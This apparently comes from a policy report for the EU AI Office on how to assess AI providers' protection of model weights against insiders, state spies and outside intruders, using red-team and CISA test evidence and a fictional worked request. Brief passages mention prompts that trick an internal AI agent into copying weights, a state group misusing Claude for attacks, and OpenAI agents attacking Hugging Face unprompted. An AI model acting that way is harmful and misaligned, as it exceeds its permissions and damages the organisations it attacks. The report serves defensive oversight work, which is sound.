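In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The defence had argued that nothing connected Ding's notes with the business in China, The Wire China reported. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and was ordered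 to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

As the case stands, it is a private theft, not proof of state espionage. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That makes the case more worrying for the Office, because a clumsy thief took files for almost a year from a company with more safeguards than most, and a professionally trained agent would probably do better.

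Ding's case is only partly comparable to the theft of model weights, because a few hundred PDFs are much smaller than a large model's weights. A cap on outgoing data that would stop someone from uploading the weights would not have slowed him.

### Other cases at AI developers

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its chatbot Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleged that Li had renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying.

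Li and Ding both had plans outside the company, and companies notice such people more easily because a resignation or a new business draws attention. A spy has good reason to stay in the job and behave normally, so catching several departing employees is weak evidence that a provider can find a spy who stays.

Model weights have leaked through people outside the developer. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about two weeks. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. The list of people who can read the weights should therefore include the staff of customers, cloud hosts and research partners that hold a copy.

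### How long spies last in vetted organisations

Intelligence agencies can vet people more thoroughly than any AI company. They may interview neighbours, examine bank records and, in some countries, use lie detectors. Foreign intelligence services have still infiltrated them. The Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage* describes two men who spied for Russian military intelligence for nearly ten years. One gathered information through his job at the Swedish Security Service, which is responsible for catching foreign spies. An appeal court sentenced one of the men to life imprisonment in 2023, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023).

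Herbig's data cover 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they began:

| How long they spied | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| One to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

In the latest group, 48 of 67 people passed information on. Of those, 34 (71%) spied for at least a year and 12 (25%) for at least five. Herbig finds the decline in long careers "heartening", but the cut-off date may explain part of it. Someone who began in 2013 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the data omit anyone still spying undetected.

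In the latest group, 44% held no current security clearance, so these were not all vetted staff. The defence cases come closer to a fully vetted group, because 53 of the 70 people whose status Jaros and colleagues could establish held a clearance when they began. They write in their summary that most people in these cases lasted less than two years, but they count only 32 of 79, or 41%. Eleven lasted more than ten years.

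Both studies include only people whom the authorities caught, so they can't show how long the average spy lasts. Undercover operations also shorten the recorded durations, since some of these people only ever dealt with the FBI. In Europe, the Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 convicted spies from 20 countries. Russia was behind two-thirds of the cases and China behind only six, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. The researchers suspect that many cases go unreported. China's low count should give providers little reassurance, because China may have few spies in Europe or many that nobody has found.

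Several million Americans hold security clearances, and only a few dozen known spies turned up among them in 25 years. Screening and the fear of prison probably deter many people, but an intelligence service needs only one employee with the right access.

An AI developer also has less time to catch an insider. A spy in an agency has to keep supplying secrets for years to remain useful, while someone who steals model weights may need only a few days. Catching the thief after a year would protect the developer's later models but not the one already copied.

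The defence cases suggest which parts of a programme deserve the most attention:

- Other people noticed worrying behaviour in 32 of the 83 cases and reported it in 23, which supports investing in a reporting channel.
- Money was the most common motive, but few of the thieves had visible financial problems. Credit checks would therefore miss many of them.
- Twenty had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, so a provider should review access after one as well as after a resignation.
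- Of the 45 whose method is known, 24 carried the material out in a bag or under their clothes. A provider that monitors only its network would miss a portable drive.

Ten others memorised what they took. Nobody can do that with a trillion weights, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets.

### What privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects a provider's staff in Paris or Dublin, but usually not people who work in California for an American parent company, so a provider can't cite it as a general reason to withhold figures about American staff. The Office has to follow the EU institutions' own data protection rules wherever the staff are.

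In Europe, an employer can rarely rely on an employee's consent to screening, because the employee can hardly refuse. The provider's security duty under the AI Act, or its legitimate interest in protecting the weights, is a sounder basis. Checking criminal records is harder to justify, because Article 10 of the GDPR allows a company to process them only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. The Code is voluntary and probably doesn't count as such a law, so a signatory may have promised checks that it can't fully carry out in some countries. The Office should ask what the provider checks in each country and what it does instead where a check is illegal.

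The law also limits monitoring. In *Bărbulescu* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages without adequate warning. In *López Ribalda* (2019), it accepted a Spanish supermarket's use of hidden cameras because the supermarket reasonably suspected serious theft. A provider can therefore tell all staff that it monitors access to the weights but keep a particular investigation secret. It could also tell them that it runs integrity tests, without giving dates. In Germany, the works council normally has to agree to monitoring software.

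The AI Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A provider that uses such a system in Europe to look for disgruntled staff, and cites it as evidence of good security, may be disclosing a breach of the Act.

### Screening by nationality

An employer in the EU cannot favour Germans over Poles, because EU citizens have a right to equal treatment at work, which the Court of Justice applied to a private bank in *Angonese* (2000). Citizens of other countries have weaker protection. The EU's main directives on ethnic and religious discrimination do not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, but a rule against Chinese citizens could still be indirect discrimination by ethnic origin unless the employer can justify it. Some national laws go further. American law forbids discrimination by national origin and often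 by citizenship, with exceptions where another law requires it.

Nationality would also be a poor filter. All 57 people whose citizenship Jaros and colleagues could establish were American citizens, 40 of them by birth, so a citizens-only rule would have stopped none of them. The Department of Defense employs mostly citizens, so these cases don't show whether foreigners pose a greater risk.

A company can better defend its screening if it asks everyone with access the same questions, for example about undeclared business interests or relatives whom a foreign government could pressure. An honest answer about outside work would have revealed Ding's start-ups. The Office should ask whether a provider assesses such ties, but not for a breakdown of staff by nationality, because that could push companies towards discrimination.

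### What the Office should receive

Totals and dates are enough to answer most insider-risk questions. Code numbers protect people less here than in a large log, because colleagues could easily identify "administrator 3, Zurich office" in a group of 12. The provider should combine small groups, and report that it completed a criminal-record check but not the result.

If an employee reported a colleague, the Office needs to know when the report was made and what the company did about it. If the EU's whistleblower directive covers the report, it protects the identity of the employee who made it.

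### What a good file supports

Suppose a provider has cut the number of people with read access from 400 to 40, ends access within hours, and can show that staff reported most of the fake bribe offers. The Office can reasonably conclude that a foreign intelligence service has fewer people to recruit and a higher chance of being caught, though it can't rule out that one of the 40 is a spy.

As an invented example, the Office might start with a 5% suspicion that a provider's staff includes a spy. If the programme has a 60% chance of exposing a spy within a year, a year without a discovery lowers that suspicion to about 2%. But nobody can measure the real detection rate, because the spies a programme missed don't appear in its records.

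The Office can therefore ask the provider to assume that one of the 40 people already works for a foreign intelligence service, and to explain how much that person could copy alone, by which routes, and who would notice first.

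## Red-team findings

A red team is a group hired to attack an organisation as a real intruder would. A provider can find out how much someone with an ordinary researcher's account could copy by giving a red team such an account and telling it to take the weights. The findings are more direct evidence about theft than a certificate or a review of documents and settings, because they record what happened when skilled people tried. A successful attack proves that there is a weakness, but testers may fail only because they had too little time or too many rules.

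### Attacks on the company and tests of the model

AI developers mostly use "red-teaming" to mean trying to get a model to give harmful answers. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, for example, recruits outside experts to test the company's models. The Office will receive many results from these tests under Article 55, but they have no bearing on theft, because a model could refuse every question about nerve agents even if its weights were kept in an unprotected storage account.

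Some tests use prompts to attack the company itself. For example, testers might trick an AI agent that works on the company's internal systems into copying model weights.

The Office should ask for reports on simulated attacks on the company's staff, premises and networks, and on the systems that store weights. If it asks only for "red-team reports", a provider could respond in good faith with hundreds of pages about chatbot answers.

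It should also distinguish red-team tests from penetration tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the EU's rules for simulated attacks on banks, describes a conventional penetration test as a useful search for technical flaws, often in a single system. A red team can combine a flaw in one system with a careless employee and a poorly designed procedure, as a real attacker would.

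### The terms of a test

Before a test, the company and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack and how. These rules largely determine what the test can prove.

Many red-team tests end when the testers gain administrator access, which doesn't show whether they could have copied a terabyte of weights out of the company's network. A better goal is to copy a dummy file, as large as the real weights and stored beside them, to a computer outside the company. This also tests the limits on outgoing data, without creating another copy of the weights.

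**Forbidden routes.** Testers normally may not bribe or threaten employees, break into their homes, or attack suppliers, because some of these acts are crimes and a provider can't give permission to attack a network that belongs to its cloud host. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for such tests, calls for legal advice even on milder steps, such as collecting employees' passwords or sending someone into the company under a false identity.

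State attackers are not bound by the limits placed on a red team. RAND's experts rated bribery as one of the most promising routes even for criminals, so a test that excludes it leaves a large gap. Excluding suppliers leaves another gap. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that regular assessments and audits rarely cover routes through partner organisations, although state attackers value these routes.

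A provider can often test what an attacker would gain from a forbidden route without using that route. Instead of having testers bribe a researcher, the company can lend them a researcher's account and laptop. It can also give them the access that an engineer at the cloud host would have. For each exclusion, the Office should ask what the provider did instead.

The evidence a red-team test can provide depends on where the testers start. Testers who start outside the company may spend the whole test trying to get in, and if they fail, their report contains no evidence about the inner defences. Testers who start with an employee's account can examine those defences from the first day, but they can't show how hard it would be for an attacker to get that account. A provider that wants evidence about both its outer and inner defences needs both kinds of test.

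A state attacker can wait months for someone to make a mistake, which a two-week red-team test can't imitate. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed in their victims' networks for more than a year on average.

**Secrecy.** The European Commission's rules for banks require that defenders not be told about a test, because people who expect an attack are more alert. If the provider's security team knew the dates, the test may still have found real flaws, but the detection times are weak evidence of how quickly the team would notice a real attack.

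### What a failed attack proves

An illustrative example shows how much the forbidden routes matter. All the numbers are invented. Before any test, the Office thinks there is:

- a 20% chance that the provider is secure against a state
- a 40% chance that a state could get in by a route the test allows
- a 40% chance that a state could get in, but only by a route the test excludes

This example assumes a 20% chance that the provider is secure, a 40% chance that an allowed route exists, and a 40% chance that the only way in is an excluded route. If an allowed route exists, each test has a 60% chance of finding it and a 40% chance of coming back clean. A test will always come back clean if the provider is secure or the only way in is an excluded route. After one clean test, the chance that the provider is secure is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4), or about 26%.

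Each additional clean test adds less evidence that the provider is secure. Clean tests can almost rule out weaknesses in the routes testers are allowed to try, but they can't distinguish a secure provider from one that is vulnerable only through other routes. Those two possibilities started at 20% and 40%, and clean results don't change the ratio between them, so the chance that the provider is secure can't rise above one third.

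The last column below assumes that the testers may use or simulate every route and are as likely to find a route that was previously off limits as one that was allowed.

| Independent clean tests | Chance of being secure, with excluded routes | Chance of being secure, with every route tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 26% | 38% |
| Three | 32% | 80% |
| Ten | 33% | Over 99% |

One red-team test that covers every attack route and finds no weakness is better evidence of security than any number of clean tests that exclude some routes. The Office should therefore give more weight to what the testers could try than to how often the provider hired them.

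The example also assumes that the tests are independent. If the same firm uses the same methods each year, it will probably miss the same things, and three clean reports may provide little more evidence than one. In a 2023 test of a federal agency, CISA found that the defenders were used to catching the agency's own red teams. CISA used unfamiliar methods and got past nearly all of their detection.

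A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If testers copied the dummy file using only means that a state also has, the provider was not secure against a state at that time, whatever its other documents show. This conclusion does not follow if the provider gave the testers unrealistic help, such as an administrator's password that no outsider or ordinary employee could plausibly get.

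### What CISA's testers achieved

CISA tests the security of government agencies and infrastructure companies by attacking them, and occasionally publishes an account. In one early example, the testers gained lasting access to a large infrastructure organisation and moved between several of its sites, despite its mature approach to security (CISA, 2023).

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* covers a three-month test of another infrastructure organisation. In August 2026 the agency published a comparison of two tests that used nearly identical methods, one on a government organisation and one on a water utility. The results of these three exercises and the 2023 test of the federal agency were:

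| Target | How far the testers got | When defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Control of the whole Windows network, and access to a partner organisation | Not within five months, after which CISA told them |
| Infrastructure organisation | Control of the Windows network and several sensitive systems, but no access to the industrial equipment | After CISA reported the weakness it had used to get in |
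| Government organisation | Full control of the network, and access to cloud accounts | Never |
| Water utility | The same, but with access that the utility provided | Almost at once; they isolated three computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes |

The test of the federal agency is the most relevant to model theft, because CISA gave no notice and imitated a state attacker. One afternoon, a fault in the testers' software sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic across the network, and the agency's tools did not flag it. At 8 gigabytes a day, a thief could send out a one-terabyte file in 125 days, less than the five months the testers went unnoticed. The agency might have noticed that much traffic if it had recurred every day, but the test gives little reason to count on that.

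The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so it could not have reconstructed the whole intrusion from them. Some of its system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange traffic but had not told the security team.

Missing technology was only part of the problem. At the government organisation, security software raised alerts about the testers but rated them low or medium, and according to Cybersecurity Dive the analysts were already overwhelmed by false alarms. The organisation also had several security centres that did not communicate with each other. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, reports that the testers could watch this happen because they were reading the security staff's email. A list of detection tools in a provider's reply therefore does not show that anyone would respond to the alerts.

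*CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from WaterISAC, a security association for the water industry, attributes the utility's better result to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly. The utility had not spent more money.

Two accurate summaries of the utility's test can also give opposite impressions. One is "Within 20 minutes, defenders isolated every computer the testers first entered." The other is "The testers took full control of the network and could reach every employee's email." Between those two events, the utility gave the testers the access they would have had if nobody had caught them. Defenders caught them again when they approached the network that controls the water equipment.

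These cases can't show how often red teams succeed, because most of the organisations had asked for a test, and CISA publishes few of its results and may choose the most instructive ones. But CISA also reports that, in its wider experience, its testers often gain access to the central directory that controls a company's Windows accounts and rarely meet defenders who can protect and monitor it well. A report in which a strong team made no progress would therefore be unusual, and the Office should look for the reason, which may be exceptional defenders or a test that was too narrow.

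### How the EU tests banks

The EU already requires some companies to undergo realistic attacks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the largest banks must do so at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). In its guide for these banks, the ECB (2025) notes that it may change how often they test. The European Commission's rules follow TIBER-EU, which began as a voluntary scheme, and set out the procedure:

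1. An authority notifies the bank, which has six months to propose a scope. The bank must list all its critical functions and give a reason for each one it leaves out. The authority has to approve the scope.
2. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how. The bank chooses at least three attack scenarios from its proposals.
3. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows. If the testers get stuck, this team can give them information or access, which the rules call a "leg-up".
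4. The testers report within four weeks of the end. The defenders then write their own account of which steps they detected, with the matching log entries, and both sides replay the attack together.
5. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan, with the cause of each problem and the people responsible for fixing it.
6. The authority issues an attestation.

Of the test documents, the attestation contains the least information about security. It must give the dates, the functions in scope, whether the bank used its own staff as testers, and the documents the authority examined, but it does not have to include any results. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance confirms only that the bank took part and that the test followed the rules, so a bank whose testers reached every target in the first week can get the same attestation as one that stopped every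 attack.

This is deliberate. The ECB wants banks to learn from the tests, so it does not treat them as pass or fail. The attestation exists so that authorities in different countries can accept each other's tests. Under DORA (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), the bank's supervisor also gets the summary of findings and the repair plan, which are much more useful than the attestation.

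An AI provider might send the Office this kind of attestation from its cloud host, because cloud companies can take part in tests of the banks they serve. But such a test covers the bank's functions, so it provides little evidence about the security of model weights on the cloud host's servers.

### Would the banks' model suit AI developers?

TIBER-EU can be used outside finance. The ECB describes it as suitable for any sector, and names telecommunications and utilities as examples. Using it for AI providers would also solve the worst problem with the tests they commission themselves, because an authority would approve the scope and see the repair plan.

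The AI Act has no equivalent of DORA's testing duty, and it is unclear whether the Office could commission such attacks itself under Article 92. A provider could still agree to a test, but the test would also need an authority with the right staff. The Commission's rules for banks recommend at least two test managers for each test, who preferably do not supervise the same bank during the test. The Office's unit is small, so it might have to ask a national cybersecurity agency to run the tests.

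The minimum test is also far too small to imitate a state attacker. The rules for banks require at least three external testers for at least 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks. RAND's standard state operation has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Even the Code's non-state attacker, ten professionals working for several months, would put in more than 100 person-weeks. Real tests often go beyond the minimum, and leg-ups save the testers much of the time a state would spend getting in. But a provider could complete a test that meets every rule for banks and still have little evidence about SL4.

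Testers also pose a risk, because attackers may want to recruit them for their knowledge of the best routes to the weights, and because they may leave access tools behind. In the three-month CISA test, the testers got in through a hidden access tool that was probably left over from earlier, authorised security testing. The rules for banks require testers to remove such tools and securely delete any passwords they obtained. The Office should ask AI providers for proof that their testers have done the same.

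On balance, the approach used to test banks seems worth adapting. An AI developer has one obvious target, so a test is easier to design than at a bank with dozens of critical functions. The test would need to use a larger team, start inside the company, and run more often than every three years.

### What AI developers have disclosed

Some developers have described in general terms how they test their own systems with simulated attacks. In 2023, Google listed copying a model's files among the attacks its AI red team simulates. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it had hired the security firm SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for periodic, broadly scoped tests by independent expert red teams.

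These describe plans and methods, but not results or rules of engagement. The companies have good reason to keep the results and rules from the public, but less reason to keep them from the Office. The Office could ask OpenAI, for instance, whether the production systems covered by its announcement included the ones that store weights, and how close the testers got to the weights.

The Code has probably not led to many more red-team findings, because it requires red teams only "as appropriate". A signatory may never have hired a red team to try to steal its model weights, so the Office should first ask whether it has.

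### How fast a result ages

A clean red-team test is evidence about the provider's systems on the test dates, against the attackers of that time. The systems and the attackers both change, and AI is changing the attackers quickly.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the work, though only a few attacks succeeded and its output sometimes included false findings. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

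Neither case shows how much stronger a professional team becomes with AI help. But both undermine tests that define an attacker by the number of people, since ten people with hundreds of agents can try many more attack routes at once than ten people alone. The Office should therefore ask whether the red team used AI, and which models. Unlike most organisations, a provider can let its testers use its newest model before any outside attacker has it. Defenders can also use that model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so it's unclear which side will gain more.

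Suppose a provider was secure on the day of the test, and each month there is a 5% chance that a new, lasting way in appears. The chance that the provider is still secure is about 54% after one year and 16% after three years, the testing interval for banks. If AI doubles the monthly chance to 10%, these figures fall to 28% and 2%.

A clean result more than a year old is probably too old to support a claim about state attackers, and a major change such as a new storage system can make it obsolete sooner. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports asking for an early update. It requires signatories to reassess their safety framework before the usual 12 months are up if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate, for example because their security measures are likely to become much less effective.

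A serious red-team finding from 2024 remains evidence against the provider until the provider can show that it fixed the weakness, because an old weakness can still be exploited as attackers improve.

### What to request

For each simulated attack in the past two years, including any that the provider stopped early, the Office should ask for:

- **The brief**, with the goal, the attacker the team imitated, the starting position, the dates and the number of testers.
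- **The exclusions**, with the reason for each and any substitute the provider used.
- **The full report**, including failed attempts and any help the testers received. It can leave out working exploit code.
- **The defenders' account**, with the time they detected each step and the names or roles of those who knew about the test.
- **Repair records** for every finding, including those that managers decided to live with.
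- **A retest**, preferably by people who did not make the repairs.

The repair records can reveal problems that the red team did not cause. At the infrastructure organisation in CISA's three-month test, the defenders had already found and reported a flaw in the server that the testers later got in through, but the leadership had given the repair a low priority.

A retest should do more than repeat the original attack. After the federal agency's defenders identified one of CISA's tools, they wrote a rule that caught several similar tools but none from CISA's other six toolkits. A retest using only the first tool would have made the repair look complete.

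### Reading an all-clear and a long list of findings

A provider may send a one-page summary saying that "the red team did not obtain model weights". Without the red team's brief, the Office can conclude almost nothing from it. The full report shows where the testers stopped and why. If they never got past the login page, they have shown that it is strong but have tested nothing behind it. If they spent six weeks inside and failed only because of the limit on outgoing data, the last defence worked, but several others failed and nobody noticed. The best of the three results is that defenders who did not know about the test caught the testers repeatedly at different stages.

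The number of findings depends partly on the testers' skill and freedom, so a report with 40 findings doesn't necessarily indicate worse security than a report with four. The Office should look at whether any combination of findings let the testers reach the model weights, and whether the same causes recur from one test to the next. If testers needed two weeks to reach the weight storage last year and a similar team with the same starting position needed ten weeks this year, the provider's security has probably improved.

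Two independent reports can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15. If 10 appear on both lists, the second team found half of what the first did, which suggests that it found about half of all the weaknesses. The total would then be about 30, of which the teams together found 25. If only 3 appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 100, with about 68 still unknown. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, so it tends to undercount the obscure ones that a state has the time to look for.

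## A worked request and how to judge the reply

Larkfield is a fictional American company that develops a chatbot. It has signed the Code, and its newest systemic-risk model, Lark 4, went on sale in the EU on 14 September 2026. On 11 January 2027 the AI Office sends Larkfield a request for information. The Office already knows some of the following from Larkfield's Model Report and learns the rest from the reply.

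| Fact | Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Staff | 1,800 employees and 250 contractors |
| People who can read the weights | 140 |
| Sites | Offices in San Francisco and Dublin, one data centre of its own and two rented ones |
| Certificates and reports | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II |
| Log retention | 180 days |
| Last red team | February 2026 |
| Security Goal | Covers criminal groups, insiders and standard state operations (SL4 on RAND's scale), but not top-priority state operations |

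### The request

The covering letter names Lark 4 and Article 55(1)(d), and states the issue, which is whether Larkfield adequately protects the weights against theft by outsiders and employees. It cites Article 91(1) as the legal basis and sets a deadline of 20 working days. It also states that Larkfield must answer, and gives the fines for a wrong answer and for not answering.

The letter also asks Larkfield to stop deleting logs automatically. Article 91 doesn't clearly let the Office order this, but if Larkfield doesn't stop, it will erase another 28 days of logs before the deadline.

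Nearly everything in the request counts as "additional information" under Article 91 of the AI Act. The ground column therefore also cites the passage in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) that suggests Larkfield should have the requested record.

| | Exact record | Purpose | Ground | Period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registry of every device and location that stores Lark 4's weights, with its history of changes | To establish which systems Larkfield has to protect | Additional information; Appendix 4.2 | July to December 2026 | Export from the registry, with code names for servers |
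| 2 | Risk assessment behind the Security Goal, and the role of the manager who accepted the remaining risk | To check that the security staff work towards the goal that the Office has on file | Additional information; Measures 6.1 and 7.3 | Version in force on 14 September 2026, and later ones | Complete document |
| 3 | ISO 27001 certificate with scope pages, full SOC 2 report, and a note of which audits covered each location in the registry | To find copies of the weights that no auditor has examined | Additional information; Measure 7.3 | Latest of each | Complete documents |
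| 4 | Every outside security review, with its engagement letter | To learn what independent experts examined and found | Additional information; Measure 7.4 | Since January 2025 | Full reports; unrepaired weaknesses may stay on Larkfield's premises for reading |
| 5 | Number of people and programs that can read the weights, including administrators who could give themselves access | To measure how many people a foreign service could usefully recruit | Additional information; Appendix 4.3 | Last day of each month of 2026 | Spreadsheet from the live or archived settings |
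| 6 | Log entries for every read of the weights on the research stores and backups, and a search for outgoing transfers above 5 gigabytes | To find copying that Larkfield can't explain | Additional information; Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 | Entries: 1 to 14 September 2026. Search: all retained logs | Unedited export with one code number per person, and the search command |
| 7 | Dates on which people with access left or changed jobs, dates their access ended, and results of integrity tests | To check that Larkfield removes access promptly and tests its staff | Additional information; Appendices 4.3 and 4.5 | 2026 | Spreadsheet with code numbers |
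| 8 | Red team's brief, full report, defenders' account, repair records and retests | To learn how close the testers got and whether Larkfield closed the route | Additional information; Appendix 4.5 | Since January 2025 | Complete documents without working exploit code |
| 9 | Every suspected intrusion on the systems in the registry, and the searches Larkfield ran for intruders it had missed | To learn whether a claim of no known theft rests on a search | Documentation under Article 55 for serious incidents, otherwise additional information; Commitment 9 | 2026 | Written answer signed by a named officer, who states what they checked |

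The log dates cover the two weeks before the release, so the entries should include the copying of the weights to the customer servers.

### The reply

Larkfield answers on 8 February, the last day. Four of its nine answers are usable as they stand.

The registry lists 11 locations: four clusters that serve customers, two training clusters, three research stores and two backups. The Office can accept the registry for now and ask for the hosting companies' invoices to check it.

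The risk assessment rates theft by a state as likely, and the chief executive accepted the remaining risk in May 2026. The assessment relies mainly on a limit on outgoing data. The request didn't cover that limit, so the Office should ask for the limit's settings and history in the follow-up.

The number of people who could read the weights fell steadily from 310 in January to 140 in December. Larkfield usually ended access within three hours, although one contractor kept it for 41 days after changing teams. Larkfield admits that it ran no integrity tests in 2026. The Office should ask what Larkfield does instead and where its Model Report justifies the choice.

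The other five answers have defects.

**The certificate covers only the customer product.** The ISO 27001 scope reads "Lark API and Lark for Business", and the SOC 2 report has the same limits. Larkfield's own marking shows that the auditors examined the four customer clusters and none of the other seven locations. Larkfield has answered honestly, but the Office still has no evidence about the research stores and backups. A wider certificate would take months, so the Office should ask: "Which review or test has covered each of the other seven locations, and on what date?" If the answer for any location is "none", the Office can direct its remaining questions there.

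**A summary replaces the report.** Larkfield sends a two-page summary written by its own security department. It says that an outside firm reviewed "weight protection" in June 2026 and found "no critical issues". Larkfield withholds the firm's report because of a confidentiality agreement between them. The Code makes an exception for such agreements in the Model Report, but Article 91 has no such exception.

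The firm may have found nothing serious, or it may have rated ten weaknesses "high" or never looked at the backups. The Office should again request the report and engagement letter, and ask when Larkfield sought the firm's consent. Meanwhile, Larkfield can answer this question: "Which of the 11 locations did the reviewers examine, and how many findings did they place in each severity category?"

**Larkfield gives totals instead of logs.** It reports that accounts read the weights 1.9 million times in the period for which it still has logs, and that every read was authorised. The Office can't tell from a total which account read a file at a given time, and it can't check the total against the copying before the release.

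Volume is a poor excuse, because 1.9 million entries would fit in about a gigabyte. The Office should repeat its original request for two weeks of entries from five named systems, and ask first whether the entries still exist. Larkfield deletes entries after 180 days, so it will delete those for 1 September on 28 February unless it has stopped the deletion.

**A finding was marked repaired but not retested.** Five testers spent four weeks in February 2026 testing Larkfield's security, starting with a researcher's account. They found that a backup program's account could copy the previous model's weights without anyone's approval. Larkfield closed the ticket on 20 March, but nobody has tried the attack again, and the company has since added Lark 4 to the same backups.

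The repair may well have worked. The Office can't order a new test under Article 91, but it can ask: "Which accounts can read the two backups today, and who has to approve a copy?" The live settings would show whether the account still has permission, but only another attempt would show whether the testers could get around those settings.

**Larkfield refuses to answer and cites foreign law.** It reports that it detected one suspected intrusion on the research stores on 27 August 2026. It says "United States national security law" prevents it from giving details. Its chief security officer signs a statement that Larkfield knows of no theft.

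The Code accepts national security laws as a reason to redact a Model Report, but Measure 9.2 allows redactions in serious incident reports only to comply with other EU law. If the intrusion was a serious incident as the Code defines it, Larkfield can't rely on American law to redact its report and still claim to follow the Code. It should also have kept the relevant documentation, since Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep it for at least five years.

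A vague reference to foreign law may reflect a real prohibition or only a lawyer's caution, so the Office should ask for the exact provision and proof that Larkfield sought permission to disclose. It should also ask for facts that are less likely to be secret: "When did the intruder first enter, which accounts did they use, and could any of those accounts read the weights?" If Larkfield answers that none could, and the August permission settings match that answer, the incident is much less worrying.

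### What each kind of record supports

Each grade below is a judgement of how often a record would look different if the claim were false. "Strong" means usually, "fair" means often, "weak" means sometimes and "none" means hardly ever. The grades apply only if the Office has the complete record and the record covers the systems that hold the weights. "Theft detected" is the claim that the provider would have noticed a theft.

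| Record | Basic discipline | Safeguards in place | Safeguards working | Theft detected | State attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | Fair | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Strong | Fair | Fair | None | None |
| Outside review of live systems | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Weight registry and permission list | Fair | Fair | Weak | None | None |
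| Unedited access logs | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Settings and history of outgoing-data limits | Weak | Strong | Fair | None | Weak |
| Insider-risk figures over time | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Full red-team report with retest | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak |
| Signed statement of no known theft | None | None | None | Weak | None |

The grades for Larkfield's certificate apply only to the four customer clusters. A red-team report is poor evidence of basic discipline because testers look for one way in and may ignore a hundred neglected accounts. Its "weak" grade in the last column applies to a test that the defenders won. A successful theft would be strong evidence against the claim.

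### Combining weak records

Suppose the Office thinks there is a 50% chance that the backup account has lost its access. It obtains two records, whose error rates are invented for this example. If the account still has access, Larkfield's permission list would look clean 30% of the time, for instance because the export left out a group that gives the account access. In the same case, the hosting company's record of who opened the backups would look clean 40% of the time, because the account might not have used its access. If the account has lost its access, both records always look clean.

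A clean permission list alone raises the chance that the repair worked from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3), or about 77%. If the two records fail for unrelated reasons, both would mislead the Office about a failed repair 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time, and together they raise the chance that the repair worked to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.12), or about 89%.

Suppose the Office wants to know whether Larkfield has forgotten an old copy of the weights, and again starts at a 50% probability that it has. Larkfield offers five documents: the registry, the list of audited locations, the summary of the outside review, the Model Report and the officer's statement. If each had an independent 30% chance of looking fine despite a forgotten copy, all five would look fine only 0.2% of the time when a copy existed, and the Office could be almost certain that there is none.

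But all five documents depend on the registry. If an old copy is missing from it, the auditors never hear of that copy, the reviewers don't examine it, and the officer signs in good faith. The five documents therefore mislead the Office in the same 30% of cases, and its confidence stays at 77%, the same as with the registry alone. An invoice for a storage account that isn't in the registry would be more useful to the Office than the other four documents.

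For each record, the Office should ask who made it, from what source, and who could have changed it. Whether two records are independent also depends on the attacker. The permission list and the hosting company's record are probably independent if the concern is a careless engineer, but an intruder with an administrator's account might be able to alter both.

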